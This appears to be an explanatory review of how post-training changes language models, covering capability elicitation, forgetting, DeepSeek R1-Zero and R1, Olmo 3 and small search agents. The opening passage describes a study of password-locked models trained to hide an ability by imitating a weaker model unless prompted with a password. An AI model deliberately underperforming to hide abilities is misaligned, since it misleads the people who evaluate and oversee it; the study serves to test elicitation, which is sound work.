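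Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, deliberately built models with hidden abilities. They trained the models to perform a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tested whether further training could bring out the strong performance without the password. A small number of good examples was often enough, and the models sometimes also regained their performance on kinds of problem the examples did not include. Rewarding correct answers often worked too, but was less reliable when the model seldom produced any to begin with.

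They say a model exhibits an ability if it performs well on typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself. In a test of translating French words, for example, the prompt can include a request to act as a professional translator but not a French–English dictionary. This definition of possessing an ability is narrower than the definition of eliciting used here, because it allows prompts but not a search over many samples.

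Default behaviour therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. To estimate its ability, a tester should also try other prompts, draw more samples and, if possible, fine-tune the model briefly on good examples. Even then, a poor result does not prove that the ability is missing, and a good result after fine-tuning may mean that the model learned the skill from those examples. Greenblatt and colleagues could rule this out more easily than most researchers because they had put the ability in the model themselves.

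The locks in this experiment were artificial, and abilities that a model hides for other reasons may be harder to recover. The experiment shows that a model can keep an ability even when it performs poorly by default, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

Leaving material out of pretraining works differently, because it can prevent an ability from forming. *Alignment Pretraining* cites earlier work in which rigorous filtering left models without knowledge of chosen technical topics. A model that has never learned a dangerous procedure cannot reveal it after a few fine-tuning examples, unless those examples teach it. However, the model may also be less able to recognise the danger, which may be one reason adding good examples reduced misalignment more than removing bad ones did.

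### What post-training takes away

Teaching a model new facts through SFT can make it worse at recalling old ones, and post-training can also make it worse at other things it did before. An average score can hide these losses. If a model forgets the answers to 10% of a test's questions and learns the answers to another 10%, its score stays the same.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared answers question by question for nearly 30 pairs of models, each before and after a stage of training. They counted a question as forgotten if the earlier model got it right and the later one got it wrong. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, so some of these changes come from lucky guesses. To correct for this, they subtracted

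F_chance = [(1 − a_before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a_after),

where k is the number of options and the a's are the two accuracies. The first factor estimates how many questions the earlier model guessed correctly. With four options and 80% accuracy, it comes to 0.2/3, or 6.7% of the questions. If accuracy after training is also 80%, the formula attributes 1.3 points of the apparent forgetting to chance.

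That correction is probably too small. The formula assumes that the later model gets these lucky guesses wrong only 20% of the time, the same as any other question. But a model that still does not know the answers would guess wrong three-quarters of the time, which would account for 5 points. Some of the apparent forgetting that remains after the correction may therefore be due to luck.

Even so, the forgetting was mostly modest. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low below 10% of questions and moderate up to 20%. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting. The largest losses were on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics clearly improved. Training base models to reason, whether by SFT or reinforcement learning, caused similar forgetting and larger gains. Larger models generally forgot less. Averaging a model's weights from before and after training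 did not reliably prevent the losses.

Some of the wrong answers that Harmon and colleagues counted did not reflect lost knowledge. A version of Qwen2.5-Math sometimes produced random text in several languages. Models trained narrowly on code sometimes put their answers inside a program, or gave a number when the test asked for the letter of an option. These models may have known the answers. Harmon and colleagues accept that their measure can reflect a failure to elicit knowledge, and that many of the gains may likewise come from better elicitation. The base models also got a few examples in the prompt while the instruction-tuned ones did not, so their test conditions differed slightly.

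Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, looked for losses beyond wrong answers. They divided a model's behaviour into what it can do with a good prompt, what it tends to do by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. They then gave seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights further training on legal or medical data. One part of the study used SFT on 60,000 examples, half of them from the chosen field. These are some of the changes after legal SFT, relative to each model's earlier score:

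| Behaviour | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Keeping track of a conversation | −16.6% | −10.2% |
| Covering the relevant points in an answer | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Attempting tasks with incomplete information | −17.5% | −54.9% |

Qwen models changed much less on most of these measures, but lost ability in other languages. One with 80 billion weights scored slightly higher than before on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following, but its score across languages fell by 16.4%.

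Not every fall in the table is harmful, since a shorter answer may be an improvement and declining a task that lacks necessary information can be sensible. The largest changes were in the models' tendencies, and some were easy to reverse. When the researchers followed SFT with DPO, Llama's loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its answers covered more points than they had before SFT. The model had probably kept much of the ability, although the DPO data could also have retaught some of it. DPO on its own caused average losses of about 2% to 3%, compared with 12.7% for SFT.

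All seven models had already been instruction-tuned, so Thede and colleagues measured what a finished assistant loses when it is adapted, not what a base model loses when it is made into an assistant. Some of what the models lost had come from earlier post-training. Limiting how much the weights changed reduced the losses, but it also reduced the gains on legal tasks.

Post-training may also take away an ability that developers rarely test, which is predicting how people respond. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word. The researchers gave the transcripts to language models and measured the probability each model assigned to the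 person's actual response.

A model that is right more often can be worse at predicting people's answers. Suppose 40% of people give a particular wrong answer and the other 60% give the right one. A model that assigns those same probabilities has an average loss (negative log probability) of 0.67 per response, while a model that assigns 95% to the right answer and 5% to the wrong one has a loss of 1.23. However, greater certainty cannot be the whole explanation. It alone would not have changed how often the models' most probable answers matched people's, and Binz and colleagues found that post-training did change this.

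Instruction-tuned, reasoning and vision models all predicted people less well than their base models in nearly every direct comparison. The differences were small. On average, they were 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training, and researchers conventionally call even 0.2 a small effect. But the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference for either the base or the further-trained models.

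The loss seems to come from what developers train models to do, not from post-training itself. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in an earlier collection of experiments. It predicted responses better than its base model did, with an average effect of 0.28, even on tasks not in its training data.

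## What developers report from full-scale training

Most of the experiments so far used models with 32 billion weights or fewer and at most a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Large developers train bigger models for longer and on more kinds of task, so small studies may underestimate what post-training can add. To check this, outsiders need to test both the base model and the finished one, but developers don't always release the base model. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Alibaba hasn't released one for Qwen 3 32B. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 are more useful cases because their base models are public.

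### Reinforcement learning straight from a large base model

R1-Zero was the first openly documented case of reinforcement learning applied directly to a very large base model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They skipped SFT because they suspected that imitating human solutions would limit what the model tried. Half of the reward was for a correct final answer, which a program checked, and half was for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned.

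Each of the 10,400 GRPO steps used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. Its answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it checked its work and tried alternative methods more often. Some of the late improvement came from doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when accuracy and answer length both jumped.

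The KL penalty can hardly have restricted this training. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. With a reward gap of 1, the reweighting formula then allows the relative probability of two answers to change by a factor of exp(1,000), while a one-in-a-billion answer needs a factor of only about exp(21) to become as likely as a common one. The practical limit was therefore whether the model ever sampled a correct answer during training.

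The scores do not show whether R1-Zero learned to solve problems that its base model could not. If the base model had a 15.6% chance on every AIME problem, it would solve about 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts, and reinforcement learning would mostly have taught it to solve them more consistently. If it always solved about five of the 30 problems and never solved the rest, most of the gain would come from problems it could not solve before. The average score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require many samples per problem.

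The base model seems to have already had much of what it needed. Guo and colleagues write that its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, which allowed it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek did not add them on purpose. Liu and colleagues found that the base model sometimes questioned its own work, using words such as "wait" and "Aha". R1-Zero did this more often, but responses with such self-checking were not necessarily more accurate.

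Longer answers are also uncertain evidence of better reasoning. The version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analysed divides each answer's contribution by its length. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer therefore becomes 0.01 per token if the answer has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less. When they removed this division, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy stayed about the same. Guo and colleagues' published formula has no such division, so it is unclear how much this bias affected R1-Zero.

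*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which covers reinforcement learning on a range of open base models, concludes that the improvement is "not merely reranking, but rather a genuine enhancement". Higher accuracy and longer answers don't establish this, because both could come from training that makes the base model's rare behaviour more common, as in many of Yue and colleagues' comparisons.

### From R1-Zero to R1

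R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the more usable R1, Guo and colleagues went back to the base model and alternated SFT with reinforcement learning. The first SFT stage used a few thousand solutions, mostly from R1-Zero, filtered for correct answers and rewritten in a more conversational style.

In the table, IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

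| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | SimpleQA | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 30.3 | 24.7 |
| Base model after a small SFT stage | 59.0 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 28.2 | 55.8 |
| After SFT on reasoning and other tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 | 24.9 | 62.1 |
| R1, after a final round of reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 30.1 | 87.6 |

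The small SFT stage raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, most of the way to R1-Zero's score. This resembles LIMA's result, but AIME problems have definite answers. A few thousand solutions are probably too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch, so the base model must have already known much of it. The solutions could still have taught it a general procedure, such as trying a second method when the first one fails. R1-Zero developed its version of that procedure through millions of attempts.

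SimpleQA scores fell or rose depending on the type of training. Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the score from 17.8% to 28.2%. The training problems were in mathematics, code, science and logic, so they are unlikely to have supplied the missing facts. The model had probably become better at retrieving facts it already stored, or more willing to try. The final score was 30.1%, no higher than R1-Zero's.

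### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 is smaller, with versions of 7 and 32 billion weights, but outsiders can follow it through every stage. These are the average scores on Ettinger and colleagues' mathematics and code tests before post-training:

| After | 7B, mathematics | 7B, code | 32B, mathematics | 32B, code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 23.5 | 19.8 | 48.4 | 29.8 |
| Mid-training | 59.8 | 31.9 | 69.7 | 39.7 |
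| Training on long documents | 54.4 | 30.6 | 61.4 | 39.7 |

Mid-training was short, but it more than doubled the smaller model's mathematics score. In test runs of 100 billion tokens each, a data mixture without mathematics, code or written-out reasoning gave a mathematics score of 27.5, while one that emphasised them gave 60.8. Including instructions and reasoning texts of the kind used in post-training raised the score from 43.1 to 48.7 with the same total number of tokens.

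Format can easily hide a skill. Ettinger and colleagues added chat data to short mid-training runs, with and without the special markers that chat systems put around each turn. With the markers, the model's score on GSM8K fell from 49.4% to 0%, mainly because the model put the markers into its own output and the grading program could no longer read the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the model scored 46.0%. The team left the markers out of mid-training and introduced them in post-training.

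Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning, then went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. After the first release, the team continued the reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps to make Olmo 3.1 Think. These are results for the 32B model:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | 750 steps of RL | 2,300 steps of RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
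| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The model already did well after SFT, which used about 2.25 million examples. Other models, mostly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the reasoning in those examples, so SFT could have taught Olmo new methods from those models, as distillation can. On the MATH benchmark, which is in both sets of tests, the base model scored 43.8% and the model after SFT scored 95.6%. The comparison is unfair, though, because Olmo 3 Think could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer in a format made for long reasoning.

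The DPO result is harder to explain as imitation. Ettinger and colleagues found that more SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made Olmo worse, but that Olmo improved when they paired the same answers with answers from a weaker source and trained it to prefer the better ones. Olmo's own answers may already have been about as good as the ones it was copying, so that copying taught it little, while the difference between good and poor answers still showed how to improve. The improvement could come from reweighting what Olmo could already do, though the team claims that the pairs extended its reasoning.

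The longer run of reinforcement learning brought large gains in following precise instructions and smaller ones in mathematics and logic. Coding performance hardly changed, and factual recall and AlpacaEval scores fell. Ettinger and colleagues report that performance was still rising when they ran out of computing time. The AIME scores average 32 attempts per problem, so, like R1-Zero's, they measure only how reliably the model solves the problems.

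### Tools, software and long tasks

Mathematics may be an unusually good example for the view that post-training brings out existing skills, because the web has so many worked solutions. It probably has far fewer records of someone operating a computer or searching for information for hours, with every action and its result. Developers who want a model to do such work have to build tasks for it to practise on.

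To build software tasks for training, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek collected about 8,000 bugs from GitHub projects. Each task gave the model the faulty code and a description of the problem. The faulty code failed at least some of the project's unit tests, and a solution counted as correct if it passed all of them. Competition programming sites do not publish their full tests, so the team had a model write programs that generated test inputs. They kept only the tests that known correct solutions passed and some incorrect solutions failed.

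R1 solved 49.2% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 43.2% for R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues say R1 was not much better at software engineering than DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary instruction-tuned model, because slow tests kept them from using reinforcement learning extensively on software tasks. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. Its strong results in mathematics therefore don't show what the same amount of training would do for long tasks with tools.

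Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a model to use a tool at a much smaller scale. Their model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, could search Wikipedia up to ten times before answering a question that required two to four linked facts. They used GRPO with five attempts per question and compared three rewards, each with three random seeds. The strictest reward gave 1 for an answer that exactly matched the reference and 0 for anything else. The others gave partial credit for shared words by the formula

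F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's words that are in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer. If the reference is "Hubbard County" and the model answers "Hubbard County Minnesota", P is 2/3, R is 1 and the reward is 0.8.

On seven sets of questions, the untrained model gave an exact match 9.2% of the time. After equal amounts of training, partial credit brought the average to about 31% and the strict reward to 27%. The best run, which trained for longer, reached 35.2%. The strict reward did worst with all three seeds. A likely reason is that fewer than 5% of answers matched exactly at the start of training. If every question had that success rate, about four in five groups of five answers would contain no success and give GRPO nothing to reinforce. (Jayadas and colleagues chose the best version from each run by its score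 on the same questions, which makes all the trained figures somewhat too high.)

Much of this gain may have come from eliciting existing abilities. The model was already post-trained, and the researchers used a tool-call format it had already learned. Before training, changing the prompt had raised its score 6.6-fold, and choosing the best of 12 variants had raised it by a further factor of about 1.7. If both factors apply to the same test, the model would have scored below 1% with the original prompt. Training then raised the score 3.8-fold. Some of that increase came from learning to finish, because attempts that ran out of tokens before answering scored zero. On the questions that needed several facts, models trained with the strict reward still failed to finish 22.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for those trained with partial credit and a small reward for correct format. Among attempts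 that finished after two searches, however, the strict reward produced the most accurate answers.

The most common remaining error was failing to identify the fact that linked one search to the next. Jayadas and colleagues did not compare reinforcement learning with SFT, so the experiment cannot show which method would have taught this better.

The software around a model also affects its results on such tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, the code that writes its prompts, runs its tool calls and tracks its progress. If a developer changes both the harness and the weights between two tests, the scores don't show how much the training contributed.

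On long tasks, a small gain in reliability can also look like a new ability, because errors compound as in the earlier 30-step problem. If a task takes 300 actions and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each action right 98% of the time completes the task about 0.2% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable completes it 74% of the time. Real agents can often notice and correct mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic. To show that training taught a new skill, a developer would need to test the separate actions and the base model's ability to combine them.

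### How much computing goes into reinforcement learning

The Olmo 3 team published enough detail to estimate each stage's share of the computing. Pretraining the 32B model took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024. With mid-training and the long-document stage, the base model took about 43,000 GPU-days. The additional reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 4,700 GPU-days. That is 11% of the base model's total, excluding the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning. A single SFT run took about 380 GPU-days, or less than 1%. Reinforcement learning for R1 used about 5% as much computing as pretraining, according to Lambert's figures.

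The developers reported these figures themselves, and GPU time only approximates computation. In reinforcement learning, GPUs spend much of their time generating answers one token at a time, so they usually do fewer calculations per hour than in pretraining.

The amount of computing used in training also does not measure how much information the training supplies. Each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers received one mark for correctness and one for format, so the rewards contained at most about 10.6 million bits, or 1.3 megabytes. Nearly everything else in those answers came from the model itself. Reinforcement learning can therefore use a lot of computing without adding many new facts. The model can still find new procedures by repeated trial and then build on them, as the small grammar model did.

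The results for R1 and Olmo 3 come from pipelines built to produce good models, in which the data, the method and the amount of training all change from one stage to the next. To distinguish teaching new tasks from bringing out what a model already knows at full scale, a developer would have to run the comparison Li and Liu recommend, with equal computing for SFT and reinforcement learning, and repeat it with a base model whose mid-training left out the tasks being tested.
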